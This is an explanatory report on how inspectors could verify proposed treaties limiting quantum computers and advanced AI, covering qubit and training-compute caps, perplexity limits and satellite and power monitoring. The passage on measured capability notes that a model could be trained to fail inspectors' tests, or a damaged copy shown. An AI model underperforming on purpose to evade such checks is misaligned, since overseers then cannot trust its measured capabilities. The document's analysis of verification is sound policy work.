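# Inspecting Quantum Laboratories and AI Data Centres for Treaty Compliance

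## What a quantum treaty or an AI agreement would ask inspectors to check

A treaty that limits a technology depends on verification, the process by which members judge whether the others are keeping the rules. Nuclear treaties have relied on it for decades. No treaty in force sets comparable limits on quantum computing or advanced AI, though several researchers have sketched one. Mauritz Kop, founder of the Stanford Center for Responsible Quantum Technology, proposed a Quantum Non-Proliferation Treaty in *Towards an Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI* (2025), along with an international agency whose inspectors would check compliance. He concedes that the inspectors would need rare skills and would have to enter laboratories and data centres whose owners have reasons to keep them out.

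Kop's model is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. States without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, the nuclear-armed members commit to negotiating towards disarmament, and all members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the non-nuclear states to check that nobody diverts material into weapons. Under Kop's version, members would prevent the spread of certain high-risk quantum capabilities, accept later limits on some quantum-enabled weapons, and keep the right to peaceful research under safeguards. They would also declare their activities, share data and admit inspectors. The new agency, which he calls the IAEA-Q, would have a governing board, a technical secretariat with expertise in quantum technology and AI, and a specialised inspectorate. Its staff would analyse declarations, monitor sites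 remotely and (where states agreed) in person, and report their findings to the members and the United Nations.

All this is a scholar's proposal, not a government text. Kop calls the treaty "hypothetical", offers no draft articles and sets no numerical threshold between permitted and forbidden machines. He thinks states might do better to begin with a non-binding UN declaration or to adapt existing bodies, because governments are wary of new binding obligations. In *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*, the European Leadership Network favoured a similarly modest step, a fuller discussion of AI and quantum technologies at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

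Kop expects verification to be "immensely difficult", partly because so much of what matters is intangible. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but they can't do the same with an algorithm, which can be sent by email. The same machine can also be used for both chemistry and code-breaking. Kop expects governments to resist access on grounds of national security and companies on grounds of intellectual property. He ends by listing workable verification methods among the subjects that still need research.

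*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argued that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and draws attention away from practical rules for particular sectors. This objection applies more strongly to the grand bargain, which assumed a scarce material and a clear line between a reactor and a bomb, than to borrowing particular inspection techniques, which a much narrower agreement could also use.

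### Quantum computers and encryption

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, physical systems such as single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits, which can hold a weighted combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures them. Describing *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ weights, so describing 300 qubits takes more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Measuring the qubits, however, returns only one string of *n* bits. A useful quantum algorithm therefore has to make the weights of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers reinforce each other, and mathematicians know how to do this for only some problems.

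One of those problems, factoring large numbers, protects much of the internet. Public-key encryption lets a sender encrypt a message with a key that anyone may see, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. In RSA, a widely used scheme, the public key contains a large number *N*, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. There is no publicly known way to find them in a practical time on ordinary computers when *N* has 617 digits, as is now common.

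In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum method for factoring a number *N*. It starts with a number *a* that shares no factor with *N*, and uses the remainders that *a*, *a*², *a*³ and so on leave when divided by *N*. The remainders repeat, and the length *r* of the cycle can be used to find the factors of *N*. For example, if *N* = 15 and *a* = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so *r* = 4. Raising 7 to half that power gives 49, which leaves a remainder of 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. In general, one looks for factors that *N* shares with the numbers one above and one below *a* to the power *r*/2, and tries another *a* if the first fails. An ordinary computer can do every step easily except finding *r* when *N* is enormous, which a quantum computer can do quickly. A variant of the method breaks elliptic-curve encryption,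 the other common family.

Even a good physical qubit, the hardware unit of quantum information, fails about once in a thousand operations, but an attack on a real key takes billions. Engineers therefore use error correction to combine many physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit. In the surface code, a common design, a square patch of side *d* uses 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits and can correct any (*d* − 1)/2 errors. A patch of side 3 uses 17 qubits and corrects one error, while a patch of side 25 uses 1,249 and corrects twelve. Larger patches help only if the physical error rate is below roughly one per cent. Above that, the extra qubits add errors faster than the code removes them, so an inspector who counts 1,249 physical qubits in a laboratory may have found one logical qubit or none.

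A "cryptographically relevant" quantum computer is one large and reliable enough to break the public-key encryption now in use. Researchers keep revising their estimates of how many qubits that takes. A state that secretly owned one could forge digital signatures and read traffic it had recorded years earlier. Newer encryption standards built to withstand Shor's algorithm reduce what such a state could gain, but they don't protect messages that someone has already copied.

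Kop's proposed treaty would cover quantum sensing and communication as well as computing. Quantum sensors use sensitive quantum states to measure time, gravity or magnetic fields, and Kop points out that the same sensor might serve navigation or surveillance. Quantum communication includes sending encryption keys as faint light signals, as China does on a network between Beijing and Shanghai. Sensors and key-distribution links cannot run Shor's algorithm, so a limit aimed at code-breaking could leave them out, and inspectors would then have far fewer sites to visit.

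### AI chips, training runs and model weights

Advanced AI hardware is much more common than quantum hardware. An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running large AI models, which it does by performing huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. In a training run, thousands of these chips or more work together for weeks or months. The software feeds the model examples or tasks, measures how far its output falls short, and adjusts billions or trillions of internal numbers, called model weights, to make the next attempt slightly better. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a wallet-sized drive.

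Once training ends, the same chips can answer users' questions, train another model or forecast the weather. A set of chips' workload is what it is computing at a given time. An inspector walking between the racks may see no difference between a data centre training a forbidden model and one running a permitted chatbot.

In a quantum laboratory, an inspector mainly has to establish what the machine can do, since a computer that can break codes is the danger even if nobody has used it yet. In a data centre, the chips may be lawful, and the inspector has to establish what they have been used for, including in the months before the visit.

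Proposed AI agreements differ in how much they would forbid. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, drafted a strict one. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of training and restrict dangerous research until development could go ahead safely, while leaving today's safe applications in use. A training run above the cap would breach the agreement even if it had been declared. *When the world's at stake*, published by the defence analysis outlet War on the Rocks, sets out a milder rule. The two countries would announce in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and would ban only those that were not declared and monitored.

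### From a limit to a judgement

The milder rule illustrates what verification involves. The parties first need a limit that specifies which chips count, how much computation is too much, and over what period. Each state then makes a declaration, a formal list of the sites, equipment and activities that the treaty covers. The other states search for undeclared sites, which the treaty covers but the state has left off its list. Inspectors visit some of the known facilities, on a routine schedule or at short notice. Finally, somebody has to weigh the declarations, the search and the visits together and decide whether a discrepancy is a clerical error, a dispute over wording or a violation.

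*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers two ways a state could cheat, by running unauthorised training at a known site or by building an unauthorised data centre. The paper reviews ten methods of detecting these violations and sorts them by how much cooperation each needs. National technical means, such as satellites, let a state watch others without their consent, so they need little or no cooperation. Interviews and on-site inspections need the suspected state's permission. The third group depends on rules about advanced hardware.

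Inspectors can detect a breach at a hidden site only if searchers first find the site, so better instruments inside the building cannot make up for a failed search. The chance of detection is the chance of finding the site multiplied by the chance of recognising the breach once inside. If, to use invented figures, these are 50 per cent in a given year and 80 per cent, the yearly chance of detection is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent. Over three years it rises to 1 − 0.6³, about 78 per cent, provided each year's result is independent of the others. Often it would not be, because a site hidden well enough to escape the first search may escape the second for the same reason.

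The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that American, European and Chinese rules already require developers to report on their own systems, but holds that such declarations cannot replace outside checks. Whether outside checks could work is less certain. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, still found that states could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. Some could be verified with existing hardware, others only after heavy investment in new monitoring equipment. Ankit Panda's *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), a comparison with nuclear arms control, warned against planning only for the worst case and urged technical work on definitions and procedures now, while a political opening still looks unlikely.

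Secrecy becomes a problem during inspection, which can expose both state secrets and trade secrets. A state secret is information that a government withholds because disclosure would harm national security. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. A government can decide to show inspectors its own secrets and accept the damage. It can also order a company to admit inspectors, but the loss then falls on a firm that never signed the treaty, and a trade secret may be worth nothing once a competitor learns it. The same information can be both a state secret and a trade secret, such as a method for controlling qubits that a start-up developed under a defence contract, or the weights of a model that an army uses.

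### US-China talks in late 2026

Any serious limit on advanced AI would need to include the United States and China, which make the most powerful models. At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that they had agreed to launch talks, but Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, wrote that they had discussed the idea without formalising it. The accounts probably differ because the two governments handled the announcement differently. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington issued no parallel statement.

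By 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was telling reporters that the dialogue existed. Six days later, both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides need only admit to shared vulnerabilities to set up such a channel, and can do so before they trust each other. Earlier hotlines have not always worked. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

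In November Bessent added that the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions involving AI. It also reports that the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips that week, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Trump spoke against global AI rules at Shenzhen, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

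An alert channel, an exchange of testing methods and a pledge about military decisions are useful, but none of them provides for inspections. The Asia Society expects one to two years of talks to produce a layered set of arrangements, with technical exchanges under political supervision, rather than one arms-control treaty. It adds that Beijing still has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models, so American experts would not be sure whom to deal with.

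Specialists outside government have gone further. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They start by arguing that broad goals must be turned into concrete claims that somebody can check. "We develop AI responsibly" is too vague for an inspector to check, unlike "no training run at this site exceeded the agreed limit since March". They then discuss three complementary approaches, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Going by the ordinary meaning of these names, the first relies on people who examine records and premises, the second on technical evidence that a claim is true, and the third on monitoring built into chips and data centres. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that finding ones both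 countries can accept will take more research, testing and engagement with officials and companies.

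## Choosing a limit that inspectors can measure

A treaty limit must restrict something inspectors can measure, track the danger closely enough that machines below it are safe, and stay accurate for the years that governments take to renegotiate. For decades, the IAEA has treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb. That figure meets the requirements fairly well, because better bomb design reduces the amount needed only slowly. Quantum computing and AI have no equivalent figure, because better software can reduce the hardware needed for a dangerous task several-fold within a few years.

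### Physical qubits and error rates

The most obvious limit for quantum computing combines a number of physical qubits with an error rate, and governments already use one to control exports. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department began requiring export licences for quantum computers based on these two measures. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits needs a licence if its error rate is 1 in 10,000 or lower, measured on the C-NOT, a basic operation that flips one qubit if another is 1. The cut-off is 1 in 1,000 for machines with 100 to 199 qubits and rises in steps to 6 in 1,000 for those with 1,100 to 1,999. Machines with 2,000 or more qubits need a licence whatever their error rate.

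The rule counts only qubits that are fully controlled, connected and working, and a treaty would need similar wording. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, note that physicists have trapped 6,100 atoms in a single array but have not yet computed with them. An inspector who counted atoms instead of working qubits would wrongly put that array well above 2,000 qubits. A count of manufactured qubits would also include defective ones. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that the best-known estimate for breaking RSA assumes a chip with no defective qubits. An attacker would have to make extra qubits to allow for defects, so a cap on manufactured qubits would be somewhat stricter than it looks.

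The United States would normally have agreed such thresholds through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use technology. But the group works by consensus, and Russia, a member, blocked new controls in 2023. The United States and several allies then adopted very similar quantum thresholds on their own. According to *Regulatory measures on goods and services in the quantum computing industry* (Alavi and Guryanova, 2025), American licensing has in effect divided the world into four groups and put pressure on other countries to match US policy. A treaty that updated its limits by consensus could stall in the same way, which would be a serious problem if the limits needed frequent updating.

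Export officials also have an easier job than treaty inspectors, because an exporter wants to sell the machine and has already described its performance to the customer. A treaty inspector would have to test a machine whose owner may want to understate its performance.

### How a qubit cap ages

In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a computer with 20 million physical qubits could factor a 617-digit RSA number (called RSA-2048 after its length in bits) in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under one million qubits running for less than a week, assuming much the same hardware. The reduction in qubits came largely from storing idle qubits more densely and doing the arithmetic differently.

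Sharma and Lau (2026) explain in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* that the older method multiplied very long numbers directly, while the newer one works with the remainders those numbers leave when divided by thousands of small primes. For example, 99 is the only whole number from 0 to 220 that leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 13 and 14 when divided by 17, so those two remainders are enough to reconstruct it. The newer method handles the primes one after another in the same small workspace. Sharma and Lau made this more efficient by looking up the table entries for several primes at once. They estimate that, on the same kind of hardware, 997,192 qubits could factor RSA-2048 in 2.66 days and 3.18 million could do it in 16 hours.

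Much lower estimates assume other kinds of hardware. Cain and colleagues consider atoms held in place by laser light. A control system can move the atoms during a calculation so that distant qubits interact, which allows error-correcting codes that need far fewer physical qubits per logical qubit than the surface code. One of their codes stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 physical ones, compared with about 1.85 million for surface-code patches of side 25. They estimate that about 102,000 atoms could factor RSA-2048 in 97 days. Their smallest designs need only 11,000 to 14,000 atoms, but Sharma and Lau estimate that even the faster version would take about 25 years.

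In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that even fewer qubits would be enough, 22,593, with a shorter running time of 3.14 days. Most of them work at Alice & Bob, a French company that builds "cat qubits", superconducting circuits designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error. Their estimate assumes that each qubit lasts about 100 years between accidental flips from 0 to 1 or back, far longer than anyone has measured. If each qubit flipped about once an hour, the machine would need an extra layer of error correction and about 45,000 qubits.

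The table compares these estimates with a hypothetical treaty cap of one million physical qubits. A ratio above 1 means the cap would have been too low to allow a code-breaking machine.

| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Time | Qubits needed ÷ cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 20 |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | just under 1 |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | about 102,000 | 97 days | 0.10 |
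| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026, hourly flips | about 45,000 | at least 3.14 days | 0.045 |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026, almost no flips | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.023 |
| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | 997,192 | 2.66 days | just under 1 |

There is no agreement on which of the 2026 estimates to believe. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares only designs with similar hardware assumptions, arguing that a small machine with very demanding specifications may be harder to build than a larger, simpler one. That is a sensible way to predict which machine will come first, but a treaty cap has to hold against any design that a state might get working in secret. The estimate of 22,593 qubits depends on a qubit lifetime that nobody has come close to achieving, so the lowest credible estimate at the end of 2026 is probably between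 45,000 and 102,000. A cap of one million qubits, which had a twentyfold margin in 2019 and none by 2025, would now permit a machine 10 to 22 times the size the attack requires.

256-bit elliptic-curve encryption is easier to break than RSA. Cain and colleagues cite recent work in which half a million conventional qubits break it in tens of minutes, and they estimate that 26,000 atoms could do it in days. A cap based on RSA alone would therefore be too high from the start.

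They could choose a lower number. By Cain and colleagues' count, the number of qubits needed for such attacks has fallen by five orders of magnitude in two decades, or by half about every 14 months. At that pace, a cap set at a tenth of the best current estimate would lose its margin in about four years. The treaty's members could then lower the cap, but machines built lawfully under the old one would become violations, and their owners would lobby against the change. The 2,000-qubit line in the US export rule would still be safe today, because the 45,000-qubit design needs more than 20 times as many qubits. But it would also forbid many machines that are far from able to break a code.

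### Logical qubits and operations

A limit on logical qubits would stay useful for longer, because it excludes error correction, where much of the progress has happened. In Sharma and Lau's comparison, the 2019 design used 6,189 logical qubits and the 2025 design used 1,399. Their own smallest design needs 1,271. With a cap of 1,000 logical qubits, the requirement would have been about 6 times the cap in 2019 and 1.3 times in 2026. The 2026 margin is thin, but the cap on physical qubits has held up much worse.

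The limit would also have to specify how many operations the machine can perform before an error ruins the result, since a thousand logical qubits that fail after a thousand steps can't break encryption. Researchers usually count Toffoli gates, three-qubit operations that account for much of the computing resources needed for factoring. If each one fails with probability *p*, a run of *G* operations has a probability of about e^(−*pG*) of succeeding. One of Sharma and Lau's designs needs 328 million Toffolis per run. It would finish correctly about 72 per cent of the time with one failure per billion operations, but almost never with one per ten million.

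Drafters could easily set this number too high. That design needs about 3 billion Toffolis spread over nine or more separate runs, so a cap of one billion operations per run would permit it. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that breaking elliptic-curve encryption takes 1,462 logical qubits and only about 58 million Toffolis, nearly always in a single run, so a useful cap would have to be well below 58 million.

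A cap on logical qubits has the weakness that they are hard for inspectors to count. Physical qubits are hardware, but the number of logical qubits they provide depends on the error-correcting code the operators run. If the hardware allows both, operators could show inspectors an inefficient code with a few dozen logical qubits, then switch to a more efficient one after the inspectors leave. Inspectors would have to work out the best performance the hardware could deliver, including with codes its owner has not disclosed.

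### Banning a use

A treaty could instead ban code-breaking without limiting the machines. This rule would prohibit exactly the dangerous use and never need a new numerical limit, but inspectors could hardly check it. A successful attack produces two prime numbers, which fit on a sheet of paper, and the victim may notice nothing.

Researchers also have legitimate reasons to run the same algorithm. Pappalardo and colleagues recommend factoring RSA-2048 as a benchmark for comparing quantum computers, because anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying two numbers. A company that factored a published test number to demonstrate its product would run the same program, with a different input, as an intelligence agency that broke the treaty by factoring a foreign ministry's key.

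Chemistry raises a similar difficulty. Pappalardo and colleagues took parts of their code-breaking design from an earlier study of FeMoco, the cluster of metal atoms that certain bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Chemists want to simulate FeMoco because doing so might lead to cheaper fertiliser. The chemistry and code-breaking machines use the same components for their most resource-intensive operations, so inspectors could not tell them apart by looking at the equipment. *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies* (Krelina, 2025) concludes more generally that attempts to separate military from civilian quantum research completely are likely to fail.

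A ban on use would still have some value as a supplement. It would make an attack unlawful even on a permitted machine, and a defector or leaked document could reveal such an attack. For routine inspection, however, negotiators would need a hardware limit, and probably a physical cap low enough to remain effective after several years of improvements in algorithms.

### Caps on AI training and chips

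Negotiators of an AI treaty face much the same choice between limiting hardware, which inspectors can count, and limiting capability, which is more closely tied to the danger. The usual hardware measure is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI set its threshold at 10²⁶. The strict agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴.

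By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each piece of training text, usually a word or part of one. A model that has a trillion weights, uses all of them at every step, and trains on 15 trillion pieces of text would need 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁵ operations. That total is far above the European threshold and just below California's.

Inspectors would have to reconstruct this total from the number of chips, their speed, how fully the operators used them and for how long, because they can't read it off a machine. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. At 40 per cent of that speed, 29,000 of them would take about 100 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need only 290 chips for the same period, which could fit in an ordinary commercial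 building.

A cap on chips per site is easier to check because inspectors only have to count the chips, not reconstruct their past use. Scher and colleagues would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. At the same 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so an unmonitored group that size poses little risk of crossing the training limit. A state could evade a per-site cap by dividing a run among several buildings that each stay below it and connecting them by fibre, so the rule would have to cover linked chips wherever they are.

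Both caps, like qubit caps, become less restrictive as methods improve. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given performance to a third each year (an invented figure), then after two years a run of 10²⁶ operations would produce a model that once needed 9 × 10²⁶. A cap on training also doesn't cover gains made after training, for example when the developer runs a finished model with more computation for each answer.

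### Measured capability and the perplexity proposal

A limit on what models can do would avoid that problem. Inspectors could give a model a set of tests and compare its score with an agreed maximum, however many chips the developer had used. But they can only test a model that already exists, so they might discover a violation only after it had happened. A developer could also train the model to fail the tests, so inspectors would have to assume that a low score understates what the model can do.

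In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers use a more basic measurement, perplexity, as a shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Suppose the model gives the next two words in a passage probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The geometric mean of the two is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4, as if the model had been choosing each time among four equally likely words. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

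Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Under his plan, each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, described the plan as a series of steps, with safeguards required before each one.

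A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a cap on computation. A developer who finds a way to train an equally good model with less computation can stay under the cap, but the model's perplexity doesn't change. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter who thought perplexity was a better guide than computation because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

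Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's loss figures in return. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, but found it inadequate as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems, so two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they can do. A developer that had reached a perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its model through reinforcement learning without breaking the rule.

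These proposals are for companies that would pace themselves, but treaty inspectors would have to allow for a developer that wanted to cheat. Inspectors could keep the test passage secret until the day of the visit so nobody could prepare for it. They would still have to confirm that the model on the test machine was the developer's best one and not a deliberately damaged copy. The number itself is also sensitive. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures showed competitors more clearly where the company stood.

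No single AI measure meets all the criteria for a good limit. A workable agreement would probably use chips and computation to decide which sites and training runs deserve attention, and capability tests, including perplexity, to decide whether the hardware thresholds have become too loose.

### Discoveries that no hardware cap covers

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum attack, were unaffected.

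A qubit cap would not have prevented this discovery, because it was made with AI models. A laboratory that made a similar discovery this way would have no quantum computer for an inspector to find. The companies haven't said what equipment an attacker would need to exploit the flaws. If an ordinary computer is enough, a state could break some of the encryption that a quantum treaty is meant to protect while fully complying with the treaty. If the flaws only mean that a quantum attack needs fewer qubits, the negotiators will have set the cap too high without knowing it.

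Earlier, in July, researchers reported in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview model had helped them find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither result affected any system in use. AI is also helping to make qubit caps less effective, since Sharma and Lau used a team of AI agents to develop their more efficient factoring circuits.

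An AI agreement might do better, because a limit on computation or capability could cover the models that make such discoveries, though not the discoveries themselves. An attack on a cipher may fit in a few pages, which people can read without restricted hardware. Two companies found these weaknesses independently, and they warned that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. In response, both plan to move their systems from the vulnerable encryption to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

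## Finding the sites: declarations, supply records and remote monitoring

Once negotiators have agreed on a limit, inspectors can visit each declared site to check it. To find an undeclared site, they first need evidence from outside the building that gives them a reason to look there. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the search has to rule out large scattered collections of AI chips as well as hidden data centres.

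Even a dishonest declaration is useful, because it commits a state to figures that others can compare with sales, electricity and building records. A state that declares 80,000 AI chips when customs records show 100,000 entering the country has to explain the gap. The comparison fails if the state can also keep a site out of those records.

Open societies produce many public records about laboratories and data centres, though a secret military programme would file none. PsiQuantum, an American company that builds quantum computers that use particles of light, is planning a large machine in Queensland. Its *Australian Industry Participation Plan Summary* (2025), a draft prepared under the Australian Jobs Act, gave the project's purpose, its location at Brisbane Airport and its cost, between 1 and 2 billion Australian dollars. But in June 2026 the company broke ground at Moreton Bay Central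 instead, so an analyst relying on the filing would have watched the wrong place.

### Heat and electricity

Commercial satellites can pick out objects less than a metre across, enough to show cooling units and equipment deliveries. Infrared images also show heat, and computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* notes that the IAEA already uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections. A state can evade both kinds of imaging by building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water.

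The more power a site draws, the harder it is to hide. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, a generation in wide use, draws about 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip including networking and other electronics. A hundred thousand chips would draw 180 megawatts. Cooling and electrical losses add perhaps a fifth, for a total of about 216 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 180,000 American homes.

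Today's quantum computers draw far less power than AI data centres. Mansfield, Echavarria and colleagues (2025), in *First Practical Experiences Integrating Quantum Computers with HPC Resources*, describe installing a 20-qubit superconducting machine at a supercomputing centre near Munich. It drew at most 30 kilowatts, while cooling down, compared with about 140 kilowatts for a single supercomputer cabinet. The whole system is 4.5 metres long and 1.3 metres wide, and the installers needed a delivery route only 90 centimetres wide. However, they had to choose a site away from tram lines, busy roads and radio transmitters, whose vibrations and signals disturb the qubits.

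Nobody has built a code-breaking quantum computer, so estimates of its power demand are extrapolations. In *Estimating the Energy Requirements to Operate a Cryptanalytically Relevant Quantum Computer* (2023), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Parker and Vermeer estimated about six watts per qubit for superconducting designs. The best design then available needed 20 million qubits, so they put its power demand at 125 megawatts. At the same rate, Gidney's 2025 design, with just under a million qubits, would need about 6 megawatts. It would take up to 20 times as long to break a key, so the total energy would be about the same. But satellites and grid monitors would have only a twentieth of the power to detect.

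| Facility | Approximate power |
|---|---|
| 20-qubit machine near Munich, peak | 0.03 MW |
| Code-breaking machine, 100,000 superconducting qubits at 6 W each | 0.6 MW |
| Code-breaking machine, 1 million superconducting qubits at 6 W each | 6 MW |
| Code-breaking machine, 20 million qubits, Parker and Vermeer | 125 MW |
| 100,000 Blackwell chips with cooling | 216 MW |

The table includes a 100,000-qubit row because *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* mentions a superconducting design of about that size that would break RSA-2048 in nearly a month. Each qubit in that design must connect to ten others, which is much harder to build than the usual four connections.

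All the estimates for future machines could be badly wrong. The machine near Munich uses 1,500 watts per qubit at its peak, so an estimate of six watts assumes a 250-fold improvement, part of which would come from sharing each refrigerator among many more qubits. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) adopts a range of 3 to 12 watts per qubit, but cites a theoretical model in which one or two thousandths of a watt would be enough. *The Threshold Theorem in Watts* (2026) cites estimates for a whole machine that range from megawatts with the best design choices to gigawatts with poor ones.

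An infrared satellite has to detect a building's heat against that of the sun, which at full strength at midday delivers about 10 megawatts to a hectare of roof. A data centre with 100,000 chips over ten hectares would give off about twice as much heat per hectare. A 0.6-megawatt quantum computer under one hectare of roof would add only 6 per cent to the sun's heat, so analysts would have to look for it at night and might still mistake it for a small factory.

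Foreign governments could also monitor electricity use, through stolen grid data or devices that measure activity on the grid. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes estimating how much computation a site has done from its energy use, but cautions that rough measurements may catch only large violations. A state could evade this monitoring by putting the data centre inside a power station, where its demand never reaches the public grid. The power station's own heat would also hide the data centre from infrared monitoring, so combining the two methods would not help.

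### Whether quantum computers need large sites

Krelina wrote in the primer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that, unlike nuclear or space technologies, quantum systems "do not necessarily require large-scale physical ...". This is true of the machine near Munich. Some plans for larger quantum computers call for such infrastructure, while others do not.

PsiQuantum's planned quantum computer in Queensland would be bulky. The site will hold tens of thousands of photonic chips and large-scale cooling equipment, according to PsiQuantum (2026). The engineering firm Linde will build what PsiQuantum calls one of the largest cryogenic plants ever planned for quantum computing. Superconducting machines would also be bulky. *Integration and Resource Estimation of Cryoelectronics for Superconducting Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computers* (2026) calculates that breaking RSA-2048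 with about 900,000 qubits would take 90 refrigerators if each held 10,000 qubits. Today's best refrigerators hold about 1,000 qubits, so the same machine would need 900 of them.

In *Quantum computers will not be that different*, Hoefler and Troyer (2026) set a cost target of $27 million for a million-qubit machine and its surrounding infrastructure, a small fraction of PsiQuantum's budget. They worked backwards from a price that customers might pay. At $1,000 an hour, a computer running continuously for five years would bring in about $45 million, of which they assign 60 per cent to construction. The target is what a commercially useful machine ought to cost, not a forecast that anyone can build one for that price. An intelligence agency would not need to make a profit and could pay far more.

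Hoefler and Troyer also expect quantum computers to sit in ordinary cloud data centres, beside conventional processors. A 6-megawatt quantum computer inside the 216-megawatt data centre described above would raise the centre's power demand by less than 3 per cent. Krelina's cautious wording is therefore justified, though the first machines able to break codes could well be large. Searchers would have the best chance of finding those early machines, and detection would get harder as designs shrink.

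### Large data centres and scattered training

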